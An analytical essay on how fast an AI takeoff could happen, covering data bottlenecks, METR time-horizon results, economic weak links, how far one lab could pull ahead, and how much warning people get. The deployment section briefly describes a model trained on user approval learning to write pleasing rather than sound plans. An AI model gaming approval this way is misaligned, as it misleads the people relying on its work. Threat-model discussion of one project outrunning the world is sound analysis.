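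Slow rounds of feedback also limit acceleration. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that, however quickly the improvements grow, growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the rounds keep getting shorter. This rules out the most extreme scenarios for skills with slow feedback, but it leaves open how much AI could improve in each round.

Some questions take a very long time to answer. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI could propose new biological mechanisms at digital speed but would have to confirm them at the speed of chemical reactions and living things. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing. But people would have to wait just as long, and takeoff requires only that AI exceed people. Waiting keeps AI behind people only where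 people have already run the trials and AI can't learn from their experience.

### Learning from fewer examples

Automated researchers could look for a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does, instead of teaching a model each of these skills. With such an algorithm, a model could learn most jobs from the same messy material people do. This is the main reply in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which estimates that companies could gather the data for this approach in a few months.

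The reply depends on distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm behind the game-playing program AlphaZero learned both games. Similarly, the human brain evolved in people who hunted on the savanna, yet people now use it to study string theory.

AlphaZero is a poor example of learning without much practice, because it had an exact simulator of each game and could play as many games as it needed. Its success shows only that a learning algorithm can work for several replayable tasks. The human example is better. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, according to Transformer, far less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed.

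Even so, learning as efficiently as a person doesn't make results arrive sooner. Someone who runs a company for five years sees one company's results, and an AI that learned equally well would also have to wait five years for them. But people rarely need many rounds. Some founders succeed with their first company, after learning from books, colleagues and less important decisions. SpaceX, another of Patel's examples, failed with its first three rockets and reached orbit with the fourth, two and a half years after the first launch. If AI could learn as people do, it might need three rounds to match them more often than twenty.

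Finding such an algorithm is a research problem, and Reed doubts that automated researchers could solve it in isolation. To compare learning algorithms, they would need a varied set of real problems, as evolution had. Forethought answers that they would have some real tasks, starting with AI research itself. They could also keep whole kinds of digital work out of training and measure how quickly a model learns them later. This would be a fair test of learning in general, but a weaker test of learning from results that take a year to arrive.

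Forethought accepts that the search would go more slowly than a simple projection suggests. The first automated researchers would still need far more examples than people do. They would know today's methods well because people have written millions of posts and programs about them, but nothing would have been written about a method they had just invented. They would have to generate their own teaching material or work with methods they understood less well. Forethought expects this to slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress would be slower but could still accelerate. If every step took 50% longer, the ten doublings of efficiency that took 40 months in the example above would take 60. But if the delay grew with each step, it could cancel the acceleration, and the case for a constant delay is only a plausible guess.

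If the researchers did find such an algorithm, the gap between narrow and broad capabilities could close quickly. Cunningham and colleagues themselves mention that a system trying only to score well on tests might discover a highly efficient way to update a model's weights while people use it.

### Records and simulations

Records of human work, such as recordings of skilled employees doing their jobs, could replace some rounds of practice. Transformer describes what Reed thinks would happen if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera, narrated their work and answered an AI's questions. He expects that collecting enough recordings to begin would take months, that the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and that researchers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He thinks such delays could together extend a takeoff by several years.

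These delays also come in rounds, one for each batch of recordings. If each batch took four months and a developer needed three, the work would take a year. Many industries could make their recordings during that same year, so Reed's figure of several years would require many more batches or much longer ones.

Courts keep detailed records, which makes legal work a partial exception to the claim that text only describes a job. A model can read what each side argued and who won. However, the record doesn't show whether another argument would have done better, and it leaves out much of what the lawyers knew. A lawyer may have settled because of something the client said in private. A model that imitates the settlement without knowing the reason will settle the wrong cases. Genewein and colleagues list this among the problems with current training, because records of other people's actions don't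 contain enough information about causes to teach a model how to decide.

Simulation could replace further rounds of practice in the world, an idea Patel calls "dreaming" and considers more speculative. A model would build its own simulation of a situation it has met, try different strategies there, and update its weights. He compares this to EfficientZero, a program that plays dozens of imagined moves for each move in a real Atari game. He thinks the program would probably beat a novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar game. But an Atari game is far easier to simulate than a market or an election.

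Reed's example of the problem is his preparation for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his turns, and the plan is useless within five minutes because the other players don't do what he expected. This is a fair warning about rehearsing against imagined people. But the Hayekian argument only shows that a simulation can't include information that doesn't exist yet. A lawyer benefits from rehearsing a hearing with colleagues even without knowing what the judge will ask.

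A simulation can therefore be useful without being exact, as long as someone occasionally corrects it with real results. If it cut the number of six-month real rounds from twenty to five, the practice would take two and a half years instead of ten. Eliminating real rounds would be much harder, because only real results can show where the simulation is wrong.

### Practice through deployment

Models can get the remaining practice through deployment, as Reed himself says. He doesn't rule out superintelligence, but he argues against a takeoff that happens inside a data centre while the rest of the world hardly uses AI. Leading developers, however, already have customers in most kinds of office work. The question is how fast their models can learn from those customers.

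Patel estimates that AI companies spend 30–50% of their computing power on running models for users, and that almost none of this work currently improves the models. He imagines that by the end of 2027, developers will use methods such as self-distillation to train models on each week of work that a user approves. A model would then be good enough to attempt slightly different work, and would learn from that too.

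With weekly rounds, twenty rounds would take less than five months. But a user's approval after a week doesn't guarantee a good result. A business plan can please its owner and still bankrupt the company two years later. A model trained only on approval might learn to write plans that are pleasing rather than sound, which is the failure Reed predicts for isolated data centres. Weekly feedback is good enough for work that people can judge within a week, such as preparing accounts. For work that takes longer to judge, it is only a substitute for the real results, and someone would have to compare the two as those results came in.

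Safety can slow deployment too. Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's study of self-driving cars, which developed much as AlphaZero did but over decades instead of hours, because developers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing. Many professions have a similar problem and deal with it by letting trainees practise under supervision. AI could begin the same way. Customers may also refuse to share their data. Reed notes that an AI company could get around this by buying or building its own businesses, though that would take considerable time and money.

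These replies make a short takeoff possible but don't show that it is likely. Its likelihood depends largely on what share of human work has feedback slower than a few weeks, which neither Reed nor Patel estimates. Both sides also expect AI to need new discoveries. Transformer reports that one side thinks AI could start to transform the world within months of automating its own research, while the other thinks it might take five years, twenty years or longer.

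### Whether gains in mathematics and coding carry over

Developers would need much less real practice if training on checkable work also improved other work. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this on a small scale. They trained a language model with four billion weights on 5,000 questions at a time, changing only the type of question and the way they scored the answers. In some runs a program checked the final answer to a maths problem. In others a *reward model*, which is a second model trained on people's preferences, scored the whole answer. They then tested each version on mathematics, programming and open-ended conversation:

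| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths questions, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths questions, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Scores on the first two tests are the percentage of problems solved, and scores on the conversation tests are the percentage of comparisons in which another model chose the answer over a rival's.

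Practice in mathematics improved programming as much as any other training in the table, although the maths questions included almost no programming. It improved conversation 45% as much as direct practice did on one test and 71% as much on the other. Training on more questions with checkable answers didn't close the gap. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many such questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 and 65.0 on the conversation tests.

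This transfer is real but incomplete. A gradualist can point out that the gap remained after far more practice, while someone who expects a fast takeoff can reply that maths problems alone gave the model about half or more of the benefit of direct practice at a quite different task. The experiment used small models and single answers, and a model did the judging, so some of the gain from the reward model may reflect preferences the two models share. More importantly, the reward model scored each answer immediately, so the results are evidence about work with unclear feedback but not about work with slow feedback.

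Evidence from larger models is less controlled. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion, but it judges that what models learn from reinforcement learning has so far generalized only to a limited extent.

Genewein and colleagues list impressive recent work by AI to show what kinds of work might soon become cheap. The list includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, faster ways to multiply matrices, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. They didn't choose the examples to test whether skills carry over, so the list is only suggestive. But a computer can do most of the checking for every item except one. The exception is a system that proposes new uses for existing drugs, and its proposals still have to be tested in laboratories and clinical trials.

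## Tasks that need many skills at once

In many tasks, failure in any one skill ruins the result. A lawyer can research a case perfectly and still lose by missing the filing deadline. In the example of 10,000 skills, each new skill added a small share of competence, whatever else AI could do. When a task needs every skill at once, steady progress in each of them can bring a sudden change in what AI accomplishes, or no visible change for years.

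### Fifty skills in one task

Suppose a task needs 50 skills and succeeds only if all of them work. If each skill works with probability *p*, and failures are independent of one another, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^50:

| Reliability of each skill | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A rise from 95% to 99% would look modest on a test of any single skill, but it makes success at the whole task nearly eight times as likely.

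How long this takes depends on how fast the errors fall. Going from 10% to 90% success requires each skill's failure rate to fall from 4.5% to 0.21%, which takes about 4.4 halvings. If developers halve the failure rate every six months, the change takes a little over two years. If automated research let them halve it every month, it would take less than five months. A task that needs 500 skills requires failure rates about ten times lower, so AI would master it later, but going from 10% to 90% would still take about 4.4 halvings.

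Failures are rarely independent, because one confusing instruction can make many skills fail together. Suppose each skill fails 1% of the time on nine tasks out of ten and 41% of the time on the tenth. Average reliability is still 95%, but the system succeeds at 54% of tasks, compared with 8% if failures were independent. Cutting every failure rate to a fifth raises 54% to 82%, a much smaller improvement than the rise from 8% to 61% with independent failures.

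Tests of real models show this kind of clustering. METR usually gives a model six attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, only about one task in 32 would have had the same result all six times.

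The table also assumes that the system never notices a mistake. If an agent catches and repairs 80% of its errors, its reliability rises from 95% to 99%, and its chance of success rises from 8% to 61%. Noticing mistakes may be only one skill among thousands, but it makes all the others more reliable. Some evidence suggests that this has already mattered. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced these tests, attributes the models' progress mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

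If a program can check the finished work, the agent can also start again. With an 8% chance per attempt, 30 independent attempts have about a 91% chance of producing at least one success. But starting again doesn't help much with the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, where it probably lacked something it needed, and it doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes, so the tests may overstate the ability of agents that recover well.

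### Thresholds of usefulness

People may suddenly get much more out of AI even if its abilities improve smoothly. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the programmer does the task by hand. The expected time is then 20 + 60 × (1 − *p*) minutes, where *p* is the agent's chance of success, so the agent saves time only if *p* is above one third. On average, the programmer loses two minutes per task at 30%, gains four at 40%, and gains 37 at 95%. Many programmers with similar work might start using agents in the same few months, even though the model improved no faster than before.

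*Lumpiness*, a wiki page about Hanson's use of the word, describes a similar possibility, in which most small improvements have little effect until one completes a set, like the last gear added to a machine.

Coding agents in 2025 are a good recent example of a threshold. Their benefit to engineers was still unclear when Claude Code came out in February, but by the end of the year, after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November, many programmers were handing whole tasks to agents.

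METR's measurements show fast progress over those months but no obvious break. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time a human expert needs for a task that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. Using the Time Horizon 1.1 version of its tests, METR (2026) estimated this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August, and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. At that rate, the time horizon doubled about every 3.7 months. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that lowered recent values by up to 20%, which would make the growth slightly slower.

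So the threshold explanation fits, although nobody has measured when programmers crossed it. Better tools around the models probably contributed too. In his May 2026 essay *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, attributes much of the recent advance to code interpreters, verification and other software that developers have added. He takes this as evidence against relying on larger models alone. Whether the gains come from the models or the tools matters less for the speed of takeoff, since a tool that catches errors makes the whole system more reliable.

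Some apparent jumps in ability may be artifacts of measurement. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, twice the figure for the previous leader two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had too few harder ones to find its limit.

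Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with length among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in the horizon.

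### The gap between 50% and 80%

A 50% success rate is useful only when someone can easily tell success from failure. METR therefore also reports an *80% time horizon*, the task length at which it predicts an 80% success rate. Marcus and Witkin emphasise that the 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons, though the two have grown at a similar rate.

The 50-skill calculation helps explain the gap. Suppose longer tasks simply contain more steps, each with the same small, independent chance of failure. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Real failures cluster, so these figures are only a guide. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

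If the trend continues, the delay between reaching 50% and 80% success on tasks of a given length will be fairly short. In METR's original chart, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, if the 80% horizon is a third as long as the 50% horizon, the delay would be about six and a half months. If it is a tenth as long, the delay would be about 13 months.

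The horizons also depend on the suite of tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 137 minutes on the original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, and 214 minutes on the larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026. METR says the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but this mostly reflects how wide those intervals are. Comparing a 50% horizon from one suite with an 80% horizon from the other could therefore make the gap look much larger or smaller than it is.

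The more serious doubt is whether these trends apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short time, and employees may give agents harder work as they trust them more, which would lower the measured success rate. Still, the slower growth is what we would expect if real jobs need skills that the tests leave out.

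### The last missing skill

If a task needs many skills at once, AI can't do it until it has acquired the last of them. AI could therefore gain skills for a long time while appearing to make no progress. In the earlier example, suppose each task needs 50 skills chosen at random from the 10,000, and every skill AI has acquired works perfectly. With 5,000 skills, AI can do practically none of the tasks. With 9,000 it can do about 0.5% of them, and with 9,900 about 61%.

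If developers start at 10 skills a week and double the rate every 13 weeks, AI has half the skills in week 62, 9,000 in week 73 and all of them in week 75. More than 99% of the tasks become possible in the last two weeks. If the rate had stayed at 10 a week, those tasks would have become possible over almost two years, after more than 17 years in which AI could do almost none of the tasks.

In practice, similar tasks need similar skills. Programming tasks share many skills with one another and few with nursing, so AI can acquire nearly everything programming needs while most of nursing is still out of reach. Change therefore reaches different occupations at different times. But if many kinds of work require the same skill that AI lacks, AI may become able to do them all at about the same time.

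Judgement may plausibly be the last missing skill in AI research. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they kept improving quickly at work that programs can check.

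This supports the gradualist's view that some necessary skills are well behind the others, but it doesn't show when they will arrive. If a useful design needs many skills at once, the number of useful designs would stay at zero even while the skills improved a good deal. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's separate study of Anthropic found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

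### Growth spurts

AI research can itself depend on parts that improve at different speeds. Cunningham and colleagues represent this with two processes that are both necessary for training a model. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and their computing costs add up, overall efficiency *A* follows from

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If both processes start with an efficiency of 1, each uses one unit of computation, so the total is two units and *A* is 0.5. If AI then makes the second process a hundred times as efficient, that process uses only 0.01 units, which brings the total to 1.01 and *A* to 0.99. Overall efficiency has not quite doubled, and even an infinite improvement in the second process would only double it.

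Cunningham and colleagues call the result a *growth spurt*, meaning acceleration that sustains itself for a while and then stalls. At the start, a 1% improvement in *A*₂ raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, so better models can help produce still better ones. Once *A*₂ reaches 100, a 1% improvement adds only about 0.01%, and the feedback almost disappears. A spurt can also end because a process is close to its natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

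They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures. Rapid progress could resume if AI learned to improve the process that was holding progress back. With *A*₂ at 100, doubling *A*₁ would nearly double *A*. A takeoff might therefore consist of several fast periods separated by slower ones.

Even with a bottleneck, the first spurt could still be large. If the process that AI can't improve accounts for only 1% of the computation at the start, efficiency could rise almost a hundredfold before progress stalls. So a gradualist who relies on bottlenecks has to say how much of the work they account for.

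### Weak links in the economy

Economists have studied the same problem for whole economies. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats tasks as *weak links*, meaning that every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit total output. How tight this limit is depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite.

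Suppose AI performs a group of tasks without limit, that these tasks now account for a share *s* of total costs, and that nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). The results depend heavily on σ:

| σ | Gain from software (2% of output) | Gain from cognitive work (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

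Jones and Tonetti's preferred value is 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. As historical support, they estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated in 1950 but had taken on no new ones. In their account, most growth came from giving machines new tasks rather than from making them better at old ones. The estimate is fragile because they used ChatGPT to judge how many tasks businesses had automated in each period, a method they call heroic.

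These calculations keep the rest of the economy fixed. When Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up invention too, growth accelerates, but slowly. If AI follows historical patterns, growth is about 2.5% a year in 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, after machines take over the last weak links.

Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), replies that automation will come sooner than this, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. People can accept that weak links exist and still disagree about how quickly AI will remove them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, mentions another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and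 AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement about growth to weak links.

The economic results bear less directly on takeoff itself, because AI can gain abilities long before they affect output. Weak links might not delay the dangers at all. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone who wants to do damage may only need to break one link. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering alone could help a criminal attack the financial system.

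### Working around a missing skill

People can use AI for a job before it has every skill the job now requires if they reorganise the work so that the missing skills aren't needed. Jones and Tonetti describe how farmers tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and later with tractors. The tractor does the same task without any of the skills of a person with a hoe. In the same way, a shop could let AI agents place orders through a direct connection to its database, so that they no longer need to click through its website. This works when the customer cares only about the result and the owner of the system has a reason to change it.

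People can also do the missing part themselves, though how that part is spread through the work can matter more than how much time it takes. Suppose a 40-hour project needs two hours of human judgement and AI can do everything else. If the judgement comes in one or two meetings, a person working 40 hours a week can direct 20 such projects. But if it consists of 60 two-minute decisions, and the person needs ten minutes to understand the situation before each one, each project takes 12 hours of the person's time, and the person can direct only three.

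Delegating to people works less well when the skill AI lacks is recognising good work, because someone then has to inspect everything AI produces. If none of it is good enough, as with the tests that models designed for METR, inspecting a thousand more attempts may not turn up anything useful.

As in research, the human part limits how much a faster AI can help. If AI cuts its 38-hour share of the project to one hour, making it another ten times faster would save less than an hour, while teaching it to make half of the decisions humans still make would save a full hour.

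## What else gradualists can conclude about takeoff

The many-skills picture does not determine how long a takeoff will last, but gradualists also use it to draw conclusions about who will control advanced AI, how much warning people will get, and what kind of system will result. Nearly all of these conclusions depend on an additional premise, and several are much weaker if the takeoff is fast.

### No single invention

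If no single skill supplies most of general competence, nobody can create superintelligence by adding one skill. Gradualists can also conclude that no single invention will create it if they add only the assumption that inventions don't deliver most skills at once. That assumption nearly follows from the view that general competence consists of many skills, so the conclusion about inventions is the safest of their conclusions.

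Gradualism still leaves room for an invention that speeds up everything else. The printing press contained none of the knowledge in the books people printed with it, but it made knowledge spread faster. A method that let models retain what they learn on the job could similarly help them gain skills faster. Patel expects even this to come in stages. He compares it to learning from examples in a prompt, an ability that OpenAI's GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and that researchers are still improving. This one precedent is weak evidence about how quickly on-the-job learning will improve. But even a model with a perfect learning method would have to learn the skills.

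### Whether one project can outrun the world

Hanson's case against a local explosion has become stronger in one respect. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers it very unlikely that a takeoff would last only minutes to days, as Bostrom thought possible, because computing power is limited and a leading model takes about three months to train. Even with very aggressive assumptions, the takeoff model it cites gives a period of months. People still disagree about whether a leading company could pull far ahead of everyone else over several months.

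A project that adds a thousand skills a week will pull ahead of a world that adds a hundred, even if each skill is a small step. Hanson therefore also has to assume that the project starts out small and that its innovations soon reach its rivals.

He was arguing against a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. A project with a thousandth of the world's AI research effort would have to become about a thousand times as productive to match everyone else combined, but one with a fifth would only have to become four times as productive. Today's handful of leading AI developers each have far more than a thousandth.

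Hanson also thought that a secretive project would lose the revenue from selling its discoveries. But an AI company can sell the work of model copies running on its own servers while keeping the weights and research secret. A company with a large automated workforce could fund itself this way and share very little.

How far ahead it gets depends on how long rivals take to catch up. Suppose they match each of the leader's gains after a fixed delay. The leader's advantage is then whatever it gains during that delay:

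| Time for the leader's effective compute to double | Advantage with a 4-month delay | Advantage with a 9-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 512 times |
| 2 weeks | about 400 times | over 700,000 times |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently doubled about every three months, so the second row is closest to the present. At that speed, a four-month delay gives the leader a useful but not overwhelming advantage. If the doubling time fell to a month, the same delay would give it sixteen times as much effective compute. Research output would probably rise less, because experiments also need hardware. Still, a company that began with a fifth of the world's effort would need only a fourfold rise relative to its rivals to match all of them combined, and no single gain would have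 to be large.

### How close the competition is

The public record so far favours Hanson. GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023. Then 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In June 2026 the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were 0.3 points apart, far less than the uncertainty in either.

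The leading company changed less often than the leading model, however. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1, also from OpenAI, replaced it and led for another 98. OpenAI was therefore ahead for more than six months in a row.

The gap is wider for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models. This measure is lenient, because it counts an open model as caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model has to score higher. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

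Other estimates differ on whether the gap is closing. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* gives Anthropic's best model a lead of 2.7% in March 2026. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

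By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was suggesting that the lag could grow to nine months. On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. Part of that gap comes from a recent change to the company's tests, which lowered the relative position of Chinese models. But Tom's Hardware also describes two obstacles to catching up. The American government has made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have strengthened their defences against *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. If these measures work, Chinese developers had stayed close partly through access that governments and companies can take away.

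The figures also cover only models with enough public test results. If a company kept its best model for its own research, a public index wouldn't show the added lead, and rivals couldn't distil the model without access to it. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models. So the evidence is weakest on whether a company could pull ahead with a private model, which is the possibility gradualists need to rule out.

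Customers may also help the leaders stay ahead. *Open-source AI Models May Slip Down the Rankings* argues that closed developers can keep improving their coding agents with usage data that open developers struggle to get. Patel is sceptical of such feedback loops. People once expected chat users or machine-generated training data to give one company a runaway advantage, yet competition has become fiercer. He suggests that developers may learn from one another by hiring each other's staff, hearing rumours or reverse-engineering products, and he expects them to copy the first successful method for learning on the job in the same way. His argument is a good reason to expect discoveries to leak, but if AI is improving quickly enough, a leak that takes four months may come too late for rivals to catch up.

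### Warning counted in steps and in months

A takeoff made of small steps should produce many intermediate systems. In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said he expects people to see concrete signs of problems before it is too late. He compared most early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction, when they would have known too little about either to do anything useful. He accepted that early work would make sense if AI arrived all at once at an unpredictable time, because people could then act only beforehand.

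But people can still have very little time to study intermediate systems, even if there are many of them. In the earlier example of 10,000 skills, suppose a serious problem first appears when AI has half of them. People then have 9.6 years to respond before AI has the rest if the rate stays constant, but only 13 weeks if the rate has been doubling every 13 weeks.

Hanson's advice depends on calendar time too. He thinks people should build a research field only when the time until they need it roughly matches the time it takes to build. If building the field takes ten years, they can't wait for a sign that comes 13 weeks before the end. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can accept his reasoning and conclude that the work should start now.

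OpenAI's ratings of its own models give an idea of how much warning people get. Its safety framework rates models' ability to attack computer systems, with a Critical level above High. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, that model was the first OpenAI launched at the High level, in February 2026. About seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*. It had first warned the public in early August that it couldn't rule out this rating, and it began giving selected customers access on 3 September, so people outside the company had less than four weeks' warning before the release began.

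The February rating was a precaution, so a model may have reached High only later, which would make the real interval shorter. The levels are also OpenAI's own categories and don't measure equal amounts of danger. Still, the warning led OpenAI to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities.

Tests can stop being useful as warnings just as quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's features for managing long records of the model's work. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, although Epoch AI had corrected the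 set of problems in between. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a rise from 28% to 80% in ten months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. If researchers need a year to build a test and models outgrow it in six months, nobody will be able to tell for long periods how fast the best models are improving.

People may also see a warning but gain no time from it. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed a September essay in which Amodei called for slower improvement in AI. By 8 October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all launched or announced new products. This is only weak evidence that they ignored the essay, because a cheaper version of a small model needn't advance the frontier. The article points out that a harder test will come when someone claims that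 an American pause would give a Chinese developer the advantage.

Close competition makes that claim more persuasive. If the best model typically leads for seven weeks, a company that pauses for two months to study a problem can expect to lose its lead. So although competition makes a local explosion less likely, it also makes it harder to act on a warning.

### Which skills come first

If skills are separate, AI may gain a dangerous one before the skill that would protect people from it. Suppose there are 20 dangerous skills, each paired with a protective one, and the two skills in each pair arrive in random order. The chance that the protective skill comes first in all 20 pairs is about one in a million. With many such pairs, some dangers will very likely arrive before the protection against them, even if nothing favours harmful skills. The harm depends on what those skills are and how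 long the protection takes to arrive.

In practice, AI doesn't gain skills in a random order. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research before chip research, and their reasons apply to skills more generally. AI companies can generate the data they need for software research, watch their own staff do it, and see results quickly. In chip research, individual specialists outside AI companies pass much of the knowledge on to apprentices. The tasks are also more varied, and researchers have to run experiments in the physical world.

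A skill can also arrive early simply because customers will pay for it. Patel points out that AI companies pay to train models to make presentation slides, a skill that an automated AI researcher wouldn't need.

Developers can train models early to break into software, because success is easy to check and the task can be repeated. Repairing a known flaw is about as easy to check, so some protective skills should arrive at around the same time. It is much harder to check that a system has no serious flaws left, or that an AI will behave well in situations nobody has tried, so skills that provide this kind of reassurance will probably come later. Some dangerous skills, such as running a political campaign or developing a weapon that needs laboratory work, should also come later because their feedback is slow.

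A protective skill also helps only once people have used it and the results have reached those it is meant to protect. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000.

The lag between closed and open models does give defenders some time, which helps only if people use it to repair systems. Epoch AI put this lag at six to seven months for cyber abilities. If it stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with Astra's cyber abilities around March or April 2027. Once people have copied an open model, nobody can recall it the way a company can withdraw access to a closed one.

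### Services and unified agents

Drexler expects many bounded services instead of one agent with its own long-term goals. He treats agents as one kind of product that services can supply. He thinks a service that builds agents for particular tasks could do anything useful that a self-transforming agent could. He also expects that by the time self-transforming agents became easy to build, the world would already have superintelligent services and little need for such agents.

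This conclusion depends on people being able to divide work into services without losing much. The critics Hanson discusses in *How Lumpy AI Services?* doubt that they can. Rohin Shah, who thought a single agent would eventually outperform the services, also worried about systems that learn or plan while they work. He noted that ordinary reinforcement learning could produce such a system if it had access to an external memory. Today's coding agents, which plan long tasks and keep notes, are close to what he described, although most work on jobs a user has set.

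Another critic argued that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make sure that it is safe on its own, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The critic added that combining them for new tasks would itself require a broad understanding of the world, and that people, the only example of general intelligence so far, are individuals who pursue open-ended goals.

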